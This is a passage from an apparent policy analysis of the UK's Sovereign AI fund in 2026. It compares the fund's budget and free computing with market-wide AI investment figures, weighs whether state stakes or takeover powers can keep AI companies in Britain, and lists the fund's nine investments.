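DSIT gave no source for the £6 billion figure at the launch, but it almost certainly comes from HSBC Innovation Banking's *UK Innovation 2025 Review* (2026), produced with the data company Dealroom. According to the review, UK AI startups raised $7.9 billion in 2025, up 80% on 2024. That is £6 billion at the average 2025 exchange rate of about $1.32 to the pound. Sovereign AI uses the same dollar figure on its website but rounds the growth up, saying that funding "doubled".

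Dealroom's *UK startups & VC landscape evidence pack* (2026), which the government commissioned, defines a startup broadly, as a company founded since 1990 and "designed to grow fast". An AI startup can also count as a health or chip company. The 2025 total therefore includes Nscale, which builds data centres, and Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that came out of Google DeepMind.

Venture capital is also a broad term here. Dealroom counts almost any sale of new shares by a startup, from the first few thousand pounds to rounds of $1 billion or more, but leaves out loans and grants. Over the past five years, venture capital funds supplied only 46% of the British total across all sectors, while other companies and their investment arms supplied 25%.

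The government announced a record £2.9 billion for 2024 in *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*. That figure and the £6 billion come from different data, so they do not show that investment more than doubled in a year. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) explains that the £2.9 billion comes from another data company, Beauhurst, and covers only "dedicated" AI companies, whose main revenue comes from their own AI technology. It leaves out investment in companies that sell AI as part of a wider business, which were 44% of the AI companies in the study. Growth to £6 billion should be measured from Dealroom's figure for 2024, which Greenberg (2026), in *UK VC Investment Rebounds in 2025*, gave as $4.4 billion, or about £3.4 billion.

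Two more counts are available for 2025. The British Business Bank's *Small Business Equity Tracker* put investment in AI companies at £5.4 billion. *Venture Capital in the UK* (2026), from the industry's trade body, UK Private Capital, implies about £2.6 billion. The table compares each count with £125 million, a quarter of the fund's original budget.

| Who counted | AI investment | What the count covers | £125 million as a share |
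|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC Innovation Banking and Dealroom | £6 billion (2025) | Share sales of any size by UK-based AI startups | 2.1% |
| British Business Bank | £5.4 billion (2025) | Share sales by smaller UK businesses working on AI | 2.3% |
| UK government | £2.9 billion (2024) | Dedicated AI companies only | 4.3% |
| UK Private Capital | About £2.6 billion (2025) | Venture capital firms and their co-investors, in venture-stage companies | 4.8% |

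By all four counts, the fund's annual budget of £125 million is less than 5% of the market. Even this overstates the fund's size, because the budget includes grants and the counts don't. If the fund spends about £55 million a year on shares, that is 0.9% of Dealroom's 2025 total. The £140 million added in the autumn 2026 Budget would raise this to 1.5% if the fund spent all of it on shares.

### What happened in 2026?

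The market then grew far faster than the fund. Dealroom's *UK Innovation Update H1 2026* (2026) found that UK AI startups raised $12.6 billion in the first half of the year, more than in any previous full year and four and a half times as much as in the first half of 2025. That is about £9.4 billion, or £52 million a day, at the exchange rate used in UKTN's *Record AI investment drives strongest UK startup funding since 2022* (2026). At that rate, UK AI startups raised as much as the fund's original budget every ten days, and as much as its yearly budget for shares in about a day.

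DSIT had pointed to the start of this boom at the launch, when it said that AI startups had already raised "more than half of that figure again" in three months. This was true, if understated. City AM's *Quantum and AI drive UK startup funding to $7.8bn in 2026* (2026) put the first-quarter total at $5.8 billion, 73% of the 2025 figure. But Nscale raised $2 billion of that and Wayve $1.2 billion. Without those two rounds, the total would have been $2.6 billion, a third of the 2025 figure and too little to support DSIT's claim. KPMG (2026) valued the same rounds at £1.48 billion and £1.1 billion, together 43% of £6 billion.

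Large rounds also make the average misleading. British AI companies completed 297 rounds in the first half of 2026, averaging about $42 million, but very few companies raised close to that amount. Nineteen megarounds accounted for about 80% of the money, as the table shows.

| First half of 2026 | Megarounds | All other AI rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 19 | 278 |
| Total raised | $10 billion (£7.5 billion) | $2.6 billion (£1.9 billion) |
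| Average round | $526 million (£393 million) | $9.4 million (£7 million) |
| A £5 million cheque as a share of the average round | 1.3% | 71% |
| A £10 million cheque as a share of the average round | 2.5% | More than the whole round |

Ordinary rounds look even smaller in Beauhurst's data, probably because Beauhurst finds more small deals. It recorded 269 AI rounds worth £4.56 billion in the second quarter alone (Bacudo, *UK AI firms raise record GBP £4.56bn in Q2 funding*, 2026). Eight rounds of at least £100 million took almost 80% of the money (Portfolio Adviser, *AI accounts for more than half of all UK fundraising*, 2026). The others averaged about £3.5 million, so a £5 million cheque would more than cover a round of average size.

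Four rounds of more than $1 billion, for Isomorphic Labs, Nscale, Wayve and Ineffable Intelligence, made up half the money British AI startups raised in those six months. The fund and the British Business Bank both took part in Ineffable's $1.1 billion round, according to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. The fund does not publish the size of its investments, but if it put in £10 million, the top of its usual range, it supplied about 1.2% of the round.

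Venture capital is concentrated outside Britain too. Rothschild & Co's *Growth Equity Update* (2026) reported that rounds of $1 billion or more made up 60% of venture capital worldwide and 73% in the United States in the first half of 2026.

Ordinary British AI companies benefited from the boom. Outside the megarounds, the total rose from about $1.4 billion in the first half of 2025 to $2.6 billion a year later, and the average round doubled in size. But while total AI investment more than quadrupled, the number of rounds fell slightly, from 303 to 297, so the extra money did not reach more companies.

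### Where is money hard to find?

Adam Workman, who runs investments at Oxford University's technology transfer company, told Dealroom that the market "resembles an hourglass". He thinks investors are keen on very young companies with breakthrough research and on older ones with proven sales, but companies in the "narrow middle" take longer to raise money and have to show more commercial progress first. If he is right, the fund would help most by investing just after the seed stage.

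By contrast, the British Business Bank found in 2025 that growth-stage investment rose 10% to £5.7 billion, while the number of seed deals fell by 27%, more than at any other stage, and seed companies took longer to raise money. This suggests that funding had tightened at the seed stage as well.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile for the middle. The bank's growth stage includes some very large deals, and the number of growth deals fell by 4% even as the money increased, so a few companies could have done very well while a typical one struggled. Dealroom's 2026 figures for all sectors fit this explanation. Rounds below $100 million brought in only about 13% more than a year earlier, while the total for larger rounds more than tripled. Workman also deals mainly with university spinouts, companies formed to sell academic research, and the bank found that investment in spinouts halved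 in 2025.

Dealroom classifies funding rounds by size, counting those up to $15 million as early-stage, those up to $100 million as "breakout" and larger ones as late-stage. Ineffable's $1.1 billion seed round therefore counts as late-stage, although it was the company's first. So some of the apparent growth in funding for mature companies went to new companies with famous founders.

Britain falls behind the San Francisco Bay Area as funding rounds get larger. Dealroom found that the two had similar shares of early-stage investment in 2025, but Britain had 6% of breakout investment against the Bay Area's 16%, and 5% of late-stage investment against 48%. OpenAI's $40 billion round that year accounts for part of the late-stage gap. The British Business Bank estimated that venture capital averaged 0.60% of GDP in Britain from 2023 to 2025 and 0.79% in the United States. Britain would need nearly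 £6 billion more a year to match the American rate, and the fund's £125 million a year would cover about 2% of that.

UK startups lack British capital more than they lack capital overall. In 2025, 74% of the venture capital they raised came from abroad, the highest share in ten years. Dealroom calculated this by dividing each round equally among its investors, and Rothschild & Co thought the true share was probably higher. In the first half of 2026, British investors supplied 77% of seed money, but foreign investors supplied 84% of the money in rounds of $250 million or more.

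University spinouts show the same pattern. Bidwells' *Capital clusters and the scale up gap* (2026) found that rounds funded only by British investors supplied 8p of every £1 of the spinouts' growth money, and that none of the 19 rounds above £75 million had only British investors. TechRound cited an estimate that the late-stage funding gap for companies built on advanced science and engineering is between $4 billion and $11 billion a year. That range is too wide to be a good guide to policy, but even the lower figure is more than 20 times the fund's yearly budget.

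The scale-up gap is therefore real, but it largely concerns who owns British companies as they grow. A foreign investor's money pays for engineers and computers just as well as a British investor's. The fund also concentrates on companies that haven't yet reached the stage where British money runs out. The average growth-stage deal for a British AI company was £36.3 million in 2024, according to Finance Connect's *AI drives shift in UK equity landscape, says BBB tracker* (2025), so a £10 million cheque would cover just over a quarter of a deal that size.

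The most promising rounds for the fund are probably those between about £5 million and £40 million. Its money could be a large part of such a round, and there is some evidence that companies find rounds of this size hard to raise. But at £5 million to £10 million each, £55 million a year would pay for only 5 to 11 investments, while British AI companies complete about 600 rounds a year by Dealroom's count.

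### What is the free computing worth?

In 2025, cloud companies commonly charged around $2 to $4 an hour for chips of the same generation as those in Isambard-AI, although prices varied with supplier and contract length. At those prices, the fund's full allocation of 1 million GPU hours would be worth $2 million to $4 million, or £1.5 million to £3 million. The final training run for V3, a leading open model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU hours, and DeepSeek used the lower price to estimate its cost. The full allocation would therefore cover about a third of that run. It would go much further for a small company working on a specialised model, such as one for biology.

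With the computing included, a £5 million investment offer is worth £6.5 million to £8 million. For a company that receives only the computing, it is like a small seed round in which the founders give up no shares, at least at first. If a startup sold a fifth of itself for £7 million, it would have to sell roughly another 4% to 8% of the company to raise £1.5 million to £3 million more at the same valuation.

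The computing costs the government less than it is worth to the company. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, which comes to about £1 per GPU hour over five years of continuous running, before electricity and staff. The research that academics cannot do because a startup is using the machine may be a bigger loss than the money.

Few companies can receive the maximum of 1 million hours. If the six with awards at the launch and the 30 or so then in talks all got that much in the same year, they would use about three-quarters of Isambard-AI's capacity. DSIT said in *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* that the fund would give startups computing "worth tens of millions of pounds" over the year. At market prices, £20 million would pay for about 7 million to 13 million hours. The fund may therefore provide computing worth a third or more of its yearly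 budget for shares, without buying any shares. Figures for the fund's part of the venture capital market leave this computing out.

### Is the fund too small, or is it unnecessary?

Critics could argue that £125 million a year is too little to change a market of this size, or that a market that breaks its annual record in six months does not need public money. Both objections apply to megarounds, even though the first implies that the fund should be bigger and the second that it should not exist. A company that can raise $1 billion from private investors does not need £10 million from the state and is unlikely to do anything differently because of it.

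The fund could still make money by joining such rounds, since even a 1% stake in a very successful company could cover the losses from several failures. But taxpayers could also earn a return from foreign shares, and the prospect of a return does not show that the company needed help.

Both objections are weaker for smaller rounds. A £7 million round can depend on a £5 million cheque, however much Nscale has raised. Capital was not plentiful for every company either, since the British Business Bank counted 17% fewer deals across all sectors in 2025. That fall does not prove that good companies went without money, because investors may have been right to reject more companies. The fund's usefulness depends on finding the ones that investors were wrong to reject. Because it has committed to investing alongside private investors, its best opportunities are companies that have raised some private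 money but not enough.

In reply to the second objection, DSIT argues that a shortage of money is not the only thing holding companies back. In the launch statement reproduced by IFA Magazine, it said the fund's computing, grants and help with procurement and regulation would remove "structural barriers that often slow British AI businesses as they scale". The government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* gives this some support. In a 2025 survey of AI companies, 66% of those that answered the question expected to need more computing power, and 71% expected to need more skills. Money was a problem too, since 53% said access to equity investment had significantly affected their ability to meet their goals over the past year.

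The survey came before the 2026 boom, and companies that fail to raise money have an obvious reason to blame a shortage of it. But the reply about structural barriers is sensible, because a private investor cannot speed up a visa or make a government department a company's first customer. However, it is a better argument for the rest of the offer than for buying shares. If computers, staff and customers are what companies lack, the government could provide them without a venture fund, and could still share in any success through options like those attached to some of the computing awards.

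### How does the fund compare with other public money?

The British Business Bank is a far larger investor than the fund. It plans to provide up to £29.7 billion over five years, according to Rothschild & Co. Most of this will support lending, but £9.8 billion is for investment, including £1.3 billion to put directly into companies. That is £260 million a year, nearly five times what the fund can probably spend on shares from its original budget. The bank can also invest up to £60 million in a single company, six times the fund's usual maximum. It put £25 million into Wayve, and in July 2026 it invested $25 million in a funding round for PhysicsX, a London company that uses AI to simulate physical systems for industry.

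The bank covers every industry, so the fund is still a noticeable addition to public investment in AI. But the bank is better placed to help with the scale-up gap, because it can make larger investments and is already bringing in pension money. Its British Growth Partnership has raised £200 million, with commitments from Aegon UK, NatWest Cushon and M&G. Pension schemes could invest much more. UK Private Capital says British defined contribution schemes, in which savers' pensions depend on how their investments perform, hold £249 billion. Moving 1% of that into British venture capital would provide about £2.5 billion, five times the Sovereign AI fund's original budget. According to Bidwells, a group of pension providers said in July 2026 that they would explore a £1 billion fund for growing science and technology companies.

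The totals for other countries' AI programmes often include computers, training and research that Britain pays for separately, which makes them look larger by comparison. India announced a five-year AI programme in 2024 worth about £1 billion, but set aside about £180 million to finance startups. That is slightly less than the £218 million that Britain's fund may have to buy shares. The two economies are similar in size, so Britain may also be spending slightly more relative to its economy.

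Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, also from 2024, was worth C$2 billion, or about £1.1 billion. It pays for computing and does not buy shares in startups, so it is best compared with the £2 billion that Britain has committed to public computing. Canada's economy is about 60% the size of Britain's, so the two commitments are almost equal relative to the size of their economies. But Canada reserved up to C$300 million, about £160 million, to help smaller companies pay for computing, which is probably more than the fund will give away at its current rate.

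France is more ambitious. Its public investment bank, Bpifrance, said in 2025 that it would put up to €10 billion (about £8.5 billion) into AI by 2029. The nearest British equivalent is the British Business Bank's £9.8 billion for all industries. If 44% of that went to AI, matching AI's share of investment in smaller British businesses in 2025, AI would get £4.3 billion, about half of Bpifrance's maximum. France has also done better at steering private money. Its Tibi scheme, which accredits funds for large investors such as insurers, has attracted €12 billion to €13 billion since 2020, according to UK Private Capital.

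The largest AI companies raise and spend far more than the fund. OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026, about 180 times the fund's original budget. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, planned to spend $205 billion on infrastructure that year, according to Rothschild & Co. At that rate, it would spend £500 million in a little over a day. Some of that spending is for cloud customers and Google's other services, but even the $10 billion Alphabet had just added to its plan is about 15 times the fund's £500 million.

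A company training general-purpose models has to compete with budgets like these, and the fund cannot change that company's chances much. A company designing a specialised chip or a model for drug discovery needs tens or sometimes hundreds of millions of pounds. The fund can pay for a useful part of its early work, but the company will still need much larger investors later.

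## Can a state venture fund keep AI companies in Britain?

Sovereign AI cannot make a company stay in Britain. Its stakes are too small to block a sale, it has attached no conditions about location, and ministers can use their main power over takeovers only to protect national security. The fund can give founders more reasons to stay. There is also some evidence that companies with both state and private investors do better than others, but a sale to a foreign buyer counted as a success in that research.

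### How do British companies leave?

The problem is most often called an "incubator economy", a phrase from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *UK risks becoming an 'incubator economy' if we don't take action*, which announced the committee's report on AI and creative technology companies in February 2025. According to Research Live's *Reforms needed to support UK AI, says Lords committee*, Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, said startups developed new products in Britain "before selling out or moving abroad", so other countries got the economic benefit. She also complained about a "complex spaghetti" of support schemes for growing companies. The government has since introduced another scheme.

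EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* similarly claims that many British founders leave for the United States once their companies reach a certain size, and that fewer than half of Britain's top AI academics stay in the country.

Britain loses different things when an AI company is sold to a foreign buyer, lists in New York or moves its research team abroad. A foreign takeover sends control and future profits abroad, but the staff may stay. A New York listing at first changes little beyond where investors trade the shares. Moving the research team takes away jobs, tax revenue and know-how, which are the main economic reasons for wanting AI companies. The three best-known sales of British AI and chip companies were all takeovers, and most of the work stayed in Britain for years afterwards.

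### DeepMind, Arm and Graphcore

Google bought DeepMind, a London research laboratory with no products on sale, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders kept the laboratory in London, where it grew much larger with Google's money. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt.

James Wise, the fund's chair, does not see the sale of DeepMind as simply a loss. The podcast Anglofuturism, in *James Wise*, summarises his reasons as the income tax that DeepMind's staff pay, the team that stayed and the billions that Google's parent spent in Britain. The companies that followed are another reason. Two of the four British AI companies that raised more than $1 billion in the first half of 2026 came out of DeepMind: Isomorphic Labs began inside it, and one of its leading researchers founded Ineffable Intelligence.

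Britain lost the power to decide what DeepMind works on. The laboratory reportedly spent years asking Google for more legal independence, and Google refused in 2021. In 2023 Google merged it with an American research team, and it now develops Google's Gemini models. A 10% public stake would have earned about £40 million from the sale to Google but would not have prevented it. To keep DeepMind independent, someone would also have had to cover its losses, which in 2019 nearly equalled the fund's original budget.

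Arm was a much larger company, already listed in London, when Japan's SoftBank bought it for £24.3 billion in 2016. SoftBank fulfilled legally binding promises to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and at least double its British staff within five years. In March 2022, about six months after those promises expired, Arm said it would cut up to 15% of its workforce, mostly in Britain and the United States. SoftBank listed the company in New York the following year, although ministers had lobbied for London.

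A large enough public stake could have stopped that takeover, which needed approval from shareholders with 75% of the votes cast. But a quarter of Arm would have cost over £4 billion even before SoftBank's bid raised the price. An early stake would have been far cheaper. Apple paid about £1.5 million for some 43% of Arm in 1990, but it sold its shares after the company went public, and the British state would have had to keep its stake until 2016. The government would also have had to oppose the deal, but the chancellor, Philip Hammond, welcomed it as proof that foreign investors still believed in Britain after the Brexit referendum.

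Regulators did more than shareholders to keep Arm out of American ownership. Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from SoftBank in 2020 for $40 billion. British ministers ordered an in-depth investigation on competition and national security grounds, the US competition authority sued, and the companies abandoned the deal in February 2022.

Graphcore, a Bristol designer of AI chips, sold because it was failing. It had raised about $700 million, and investors valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020, but in 2022 it lost $205 million on revenue of only $2.7 million. SoftBank bought it in July 2024 for an undisclosed price, reportedly about $600 million. The headquarters stayed in Bristol, though Graphcore has since announced a £1 billion expansion in India. A £10 million investment would have covered less than a month of its losses. Large orders would have helped more, which supports the government's promise to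 buy British chips.

Graphcore's history also shows that skills can survive a bad sale. Its founders had already built another Bristol chip company, Icera, which Nvidia bought in 2011 and closed in 2015. They started Graphcore in Bristol the next year.

### What can a small shareholder prevent?

In March 2026, before the launch, Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the fund would invest in important AI companies, "anchoring them here to drive national advantage" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Shares can keep a company in Britain only if they carry enough votes. Under British company law, a shareholder needs more than 25% of the votes to block a special resolution, which is required to change a company's constitution.

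The fund will rarely own that much. If a startup sells a fifth of itself for £7 million and the fund supplies £5 million, the fund gets about 14%. If the company then sells a fifth of itself in each of two later rounds and the fund buys nothing, the fund's share falls to about 9%. British venture agreements also usually include "drag-along" rights, which let a large enough majority of shareholders force the rest to sell. Investors want these rights because buyers normally insist on getting the whole company. The fund could therefore vote against a sale and still be forced to sell its shares.

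Even with a small stake, the fund can negotiate for rights that ordinary shareholders don't get, such as a board seat, regular information or a veto over particular decisions. Founders and other investors are more likely to accept a veto over something narrow, such as selling technology to a hostile state, than a veto over the sale of the company.

A right of first refusal is weaker still, because the fund can use it only when a company next raises money. If a foreign buyer takes over the company first, there may never be a next round. The right might still be useful for investing more in a company that is doing well, but the fund would have to pay the market price.

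Some British founders set up an American parent company because American investors prefer one. The offer to pay a startup's legal fees when it becomes a UK limited company would help them reverse this. The switch puts the parent under British company law and usually makes it a UK taxpayer. But the company could keep most of its engineers in California, and its shareholders could vote to move the parent back to America.

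### Has the fund set any conditions?

The government attached no conditions to the fund's investments, according to freedom of information replies obtained by The New Contract, a campaign group. Darling, the group's head, concluded in *Who owns the future?* that the state was "helpless" to stop the companies relocating or selling to a large technology firm. The law firm Travers Smith also found that the fund does not require companies to stay in the UK, but thought this was probably right because compulsion rarely produces the best companies. The firm added that the fund's success would then depend on offering founders more than they could get elsewhere.

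Ministers did not contradict this when peers raised it on 1 June 2026. One peer said the tragedy was losing companies to foreign funders once they were ready to grow, and asked what the government would do to keep their headquarters in Britain. Baroness Lloyd, the minister answering, listed public computing, government purchasing and AI growth zones (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She also cited foreign investment in Britain as a sign of the country's appeal. These all give companies reasons to stay, but none would oblige them to.

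Israel has a policy between imposing no conditions and banning companies from leaving. Companies that have received state research grants can transfer the resulting technology abroad, but they may have to repay up to six times the grant. The multiple is lower if most of the research staff stay in Israel. A similar charge in Britain would not stop a multibillion-pound takeover, but it would compensate taxpayers and give the buyer a reason to keep the laboratory open in Britain. It would be easier to justify for the fund's grants and free computing, for which companies give up little, than for shares the fund buys at market price.

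The government could also ask for a "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions. It has one in Rolls-Royce and another in the satellite company OneWeb, which it rescued in 2020 with an Indian group. When OneWeb merged with France's Eutelsat in 2023, Britain kept special rights over security and the location of the headquarters. But Britain had paid about £400 million for its stake, and the fund would have much less bargaining power with a £5 million cheque, especially if the founder had other offers.

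### Can public investors pay for later rounds?

The most promising way to keep an AI company in Britain is to have British money ready when it needs to grow. In its May 2026 strategy, Sovereign AI said that its early investment and support would build "the roots" and attract the capital to keep companies in the country. The fund's maximum cheque is too small to do this alone, so it depends on larger public and private investors.

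Other public investors have started to invest alongside the Sovereign AI fund. The British Business Bank joined it in Fractile's round of more than £500 million, and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which backs technology with both military and civilian uses, joined it in a $70 million round for the defence company Agon. These deals give companies more shareholders who care about Britain, but they don't give the state control. If the bank put its £60 million maximum into a company worth £5 billion and the Sovereign AI fund added £10 million, they would together own 1.4%.

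The European Union's planned Scaleup Europe Fund is closer to the necessary size. According to Travers Smith, it would have €5 billion, invest €100 million or more at a time, and lead funding rounds. A lead investor negotiates the terms, so it has a better chance of getting a board seat or a promise about where research will happen. A lead investor also gives a founder an alternative to selling the company.

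Wise blames the lack of such money partly on pension rules. He argues that a cap on fees discouraged pension funds from paying venture capitalists to spend ten years helping to build a company. He recalls that a coal miners' pension fund put a small part of its money into his early fund and profited from companies such as Revolut. Since then, Canadians, Danes and Americans have shared in Britain's successes, but few British savers have. British pension money would keep more of the profits in Britain, but it would not necessarily prevent a company's sale, because trustees have a duty to their members and would usually accept a good offer.

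### When can ministers block a takeover?

The National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, gives ministers much more power over a takeover than any stake the fund is likely to hold would. Ministers can block a deal, impose conditions or order a buyer to sell what it has already bought. In 17 sensitive sectors, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company. Ministers can also examine smaller deals that give the buyer significant influence.

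According to Russell-Cooke's *Investing in AI companies*, the AI category for compulsory notification covers only AI used for identification or tracking, advanced robotics or cyber security. A company using AI to discover drugs might therefore fall outside it, unless its work came under another sector such as synthetic biology. Chip designers and defence companies are covered separately. Ministers can still call in a deal outside the 17 sectors, but only if they know about it and suspect a security risk.

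Ministers cannot block a sale just because Britain would lose jobs, profits or a promising company. In 2022 they blocked or unwound five deals, including Chinese-owned Nexperia's purchase of a chip factory in Newport, and every buyer had links to China or Russia. Buyers from allied countries usually get permission, sometimes with conditions. After the American cut-off of June 2026, a government could more easily argue that an American takeover was a security risk. It would have to weigh that risk against British startups' need for American investment, since investors pay less for a company they may not be allowed to sell.

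The Act also covers takeovers rather than gradual departures. If a company keeps its British owners but hires its next 200 engineers in San Francisco, the government has no deal to block.

### Does state venture capital work?

*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010), an early version of the largest study of the question, covered 21,852 companies in 25 countries that first received venture capital between 2000 and 2008. About 9% had some money from a state-backed investor. By 2009, 18.9% of the companies with some state-backed money had reached a successful "exit" (a stock market listing or a sale to another company), compared with 15.3% of those with private money alone.

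The advantage depended on how much of the money came from the state. Companies that got a moderate share from state-backed investors did better than privately funded ones, while those that got most of it that way did worse. To check whether state investors had simply picked better companies, the study used differences in how much state-backed money was available in each country and year, which affected a company's chance of getting some but not its quality. The pattern remained, which makes it more likely that the money itself had an effect, though availability might also have reflected other government support for startups.

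Two of their other findings are less encouraging for Sovereign AI. The poor results of companies funded mainly by the state came largely from investments made when private money was plentiful, as it is for AI now. Private funds with state support, such as matching money or tax credits, improved on purely private funding, but funds that governments owned outright, like Sovereign AI, did not. These results come from a working paper, and a state-owned fund run by experienced venture capitalists may differ from the ones in the sample.

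The published article, *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015), focused on how much money companies raised. Companies with both state-backed and private investors raised more than those with only private investors, and much more than those with only state-backed ones. Countries and periods with more state-backed money also had more venture-funded companies and more funding per company. This suggests that public money mostly added to private money instead of replacing it.

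Canada may be an exception. *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008) found signs that state-backed investors there had crowded out private ones and given companies less useful help. State-backed investors had funded over half of the Canadian companies in the later international sample, compared with about 5% of the American ones. Sovereign AI's share of the British market is so small that it could hardly crowd out private investors nationally, though it might still displace one in a particular round.

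None of this research shows that state money keeps companies at home. DeepMind's sale to Google would count as a success in the 2010 study, and Graphcore's sale to SoftBank might too. The study counted a sale as a failure if the price was known to be below the total invested, but it had prices for only 23% of exits, and SoftBank did not publish what it paid for Graphcore.

### Why do such programmes fail?

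Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School, collected the failures in his 2009 book *Boulevard of Broken Dreams* and blamed two main problems. The first is that officials often do not understand how venture capital works. They back places or industries that private investors have good reasons to avoid, make programmes too small to matter or so large that they crowd out private investors, and lose patience before results can appear. The second is capture, when people close to a programme turn it to their own benefit. In Australia, for instance, some publicly funded startup incubators had young companies spend much of their grant money on the incubators' own services.

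His best-known success is Yozma, which Israel launched in 1993 with $100 million. Most of the money went into ten private funds, each of which had to find a foreign partner. The private investors could later buy out the state's share cheaply, so they kept most of the profit if the fund did well. Israel soon had a large venture capital industry. Foreigners bought many of its companies, but much of their research stayed in Israel. Intel bought Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, for $15 billion in 2017 and kept the company's headquarters in Jerusalem.

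### How did earlier British funds do?

Britain's earlier government-backed venture funds had mixed results. The National Audit Office reported in 2009 that the government had put more than £300 million into venture capital funds since 2000 and that the oldest were performing poorly. A study by Paul Nightingale and colleagues that year found that British funds mixing public and private money had modest benefits for the companies they backed. Many of the funds were too small to keep supporting their best companies, a risk Sovereign AI also faces.

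The Future Fund was an emergency scheme to help startups through the Covid pandemic. It lent £1.14 billion to 1,190 companies in 2020 and 2021, on condition that private investors put in at least as much. The loans turned into shares when a company next raised money, so taxpayers came to own part of companies such as Bolton Wanderers football club and Killing Kittens, which organises sex parties. Officials had doubted the scheme's value for money, partly because strong companies could raise money on better terms elsewhere and weaker ones had more reason to apply. Many of the companies have since failed.

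To get a loan from the scheme, a company needed at least half of its staff in the UK or at least half of its revenue from UK sales, but it did not have to promise to stay. An early rule requiring a British parent company also excluded British startups that had formed an American parent to join programmes such as Y Combinator, and ministers soon relaxed it.

British Patient Capital, part of the British Business Bank, has invested since 2018 and began with £2.5 billion to commit over ten years. It invests mostly through private funds, which is closer to the model that did well in the 2010 study. Its paper profits rose sharply in the technology boom of 2021, but the bank then reported losses as valuations fell. Early returns on venture capital are a poor guide to final returns, so even a large paper gain at Sovereign AI by 2028 would not prove much.

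Additionality is harder to measure than profit. Evaluators of British schemes have relied heavily on asking companies and fund managers what they would have done without public money, and people who hope to receive more have a reason to say they needed it. The Sovereign AI fund could do better by also tracking companies it nearly backed. Because it chooses investments one at a time, it could score each candidate and later compare those just above the cutoff with those just below. But with only 40 to 50 investments, one very successful company could distort the result.

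### Does the fund's design fit the evidence?

| What went with better results | The fund's design |
|---|---|
| Private investors supply most of the money | It invests alongside them, but has announced no limit on its share of a round |
| Private managers run the money with state support | The state owns the fund, though former venture capitalists run it |
| The state invests when private money is scarce | It launched during a record boom in AI investment |
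| There is enough money for later rounds | Cheques stop at £10 million, and other public investors may add more |
| Support lasts long enough for companies to mature | The original budget probably covers four years |
| Companies stay open to foreign investors and markets | It welcomes foreign co-investors |

The fund does best on openness and on using people who know the business. Its independent committee also gives some protection against ministers choosing favourites, although hiring from a small industry creates conflicts of interest.

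The first row of the table conflicts with the aim of making a difference. The fund matters most where private money is short, but there it would probably supply most of the round, and companies funded mainly by the state tended to do worse. In a £500 million round, the fund's share would easily stay within the range associated with success, but its money would hardly matter. Rounds of £10 million to £40 million are a reasonable compromise, because the fund could supply a useful amount while private investors put in at least half.

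### Profit or national purpose?

The theory behind public venture capital gives the state a reason to welcome a profitable sale. Travers Smith sees the influence of the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argued in *The Entrepreneurial State* that governments take big risks on new technology and should share in the rewards.

Suppose the fund puts £5 million into each of 40 companies, £200 million in all, and most of them fail. It still owns 5% of one survivor when an American company offers £4 billion for it. Selling would bring the fund £200 million, as much as it had invested in all 40. If a condition in the original deal blocked the sale, the fund would miss out on that money and the other shareholders would miss out on £3.8 billion. Private investors who knew about the condition in advance would have offered the founders less or stayed away, and the company might never have become worth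 buying.

The national interest would sometimes justify that cost. A defence company whose technology British forces rely on is worth more to Britain than its market value, and the government can use its takeover powers or a golden share to protect it. For most other companies, it would be more sensible to let the owners sell and focus on keeping the laboratory in Britain. SoftBank's promises did this at Arm for five years.

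Narayan told MPs that the government would assess the fund on "growing and anchoring" important companies in the UK, attracting private capital and strengthening the wider industry, along with the usual controls on public money. He did not say how the government would measure anchoring or which aim would come first. DeepMind would count as a failure since 2014 if anchoring meant keeping British owners, but probably as the country's greatest success if it meant keeping most of a company's research in Britain.

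The business department may one day have to choose between these aims. It probably oversees the fund, and since Burnham's reorganisation in July 2026 it has also included the Investment Security Unit, which screens takeovers. If an American company bids for one of the fund's best investments, the department could profit from a sale that it is supposed to judge on security grounds alone.

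## Which companies has the fund backed, and do they fit the argument?

By early December 2026 the government had announced that the fund had bought shares in nine companies. Most fit the argument about growth, a few fit the one about security, and none mainly serves public services. Five were raising $100 million or more when the fund invested, so they were among the British AI companies that least needed an investment of £10 million or less.

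### The nine investments

The fund does not disclose how much it invests in each company. When the fund backed Ineffable Intelligence, the UK government said that venture funds usually treat such figures as commercially sensitive. The table therefore gives the total size of each funding round, along with the part of the government's argument that each company mainly serves.

| Company and date | What it makes | Whole round | Other investors | Aim served |
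|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum, 16 April | Software that lets different kinds of chip work together | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Growth, some security |
| Ineffable Intelligence, 27 April | AI that learns from its own experience | $1.1 billion | Sequoia, Nvidia, British Business Bank | Growth |
| Isomorphic Labs, 12 May | AI that designs medicines | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital (lead), Alphabet, GV, CapitalG, MGX, Temasek | Growth |
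| CuspAI, 20 July | AI that designs new materials | $450 million | Kleiner Perkins and NEA (leads), Bezos Expeditions, Invest-NL | Growth |
| OLIX, 30 July | Chips for running AI models | Nine figures | Unconfirmed | Growth, some security |
| Augur, 14 October | Software that spots and tracks incidents across cameras | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Security |
| Potential Sciences, 5 November | AI for chemistry, based on the laws of physics | Eight figures | Twin Path Ventures, Nauta Capital and others | Growth |
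| Fractile, 11 November | Chips for running AI models | Over £500 million | CapitalG, Lightspeed, Redpoint, British Business Bank | Growth, some security |
| Agon, 23 November | Simulated battlefields for training military AI | $70 million | National Security Strategic Investment Fund, Northzone, Lakestar, Lux Capital | Security |

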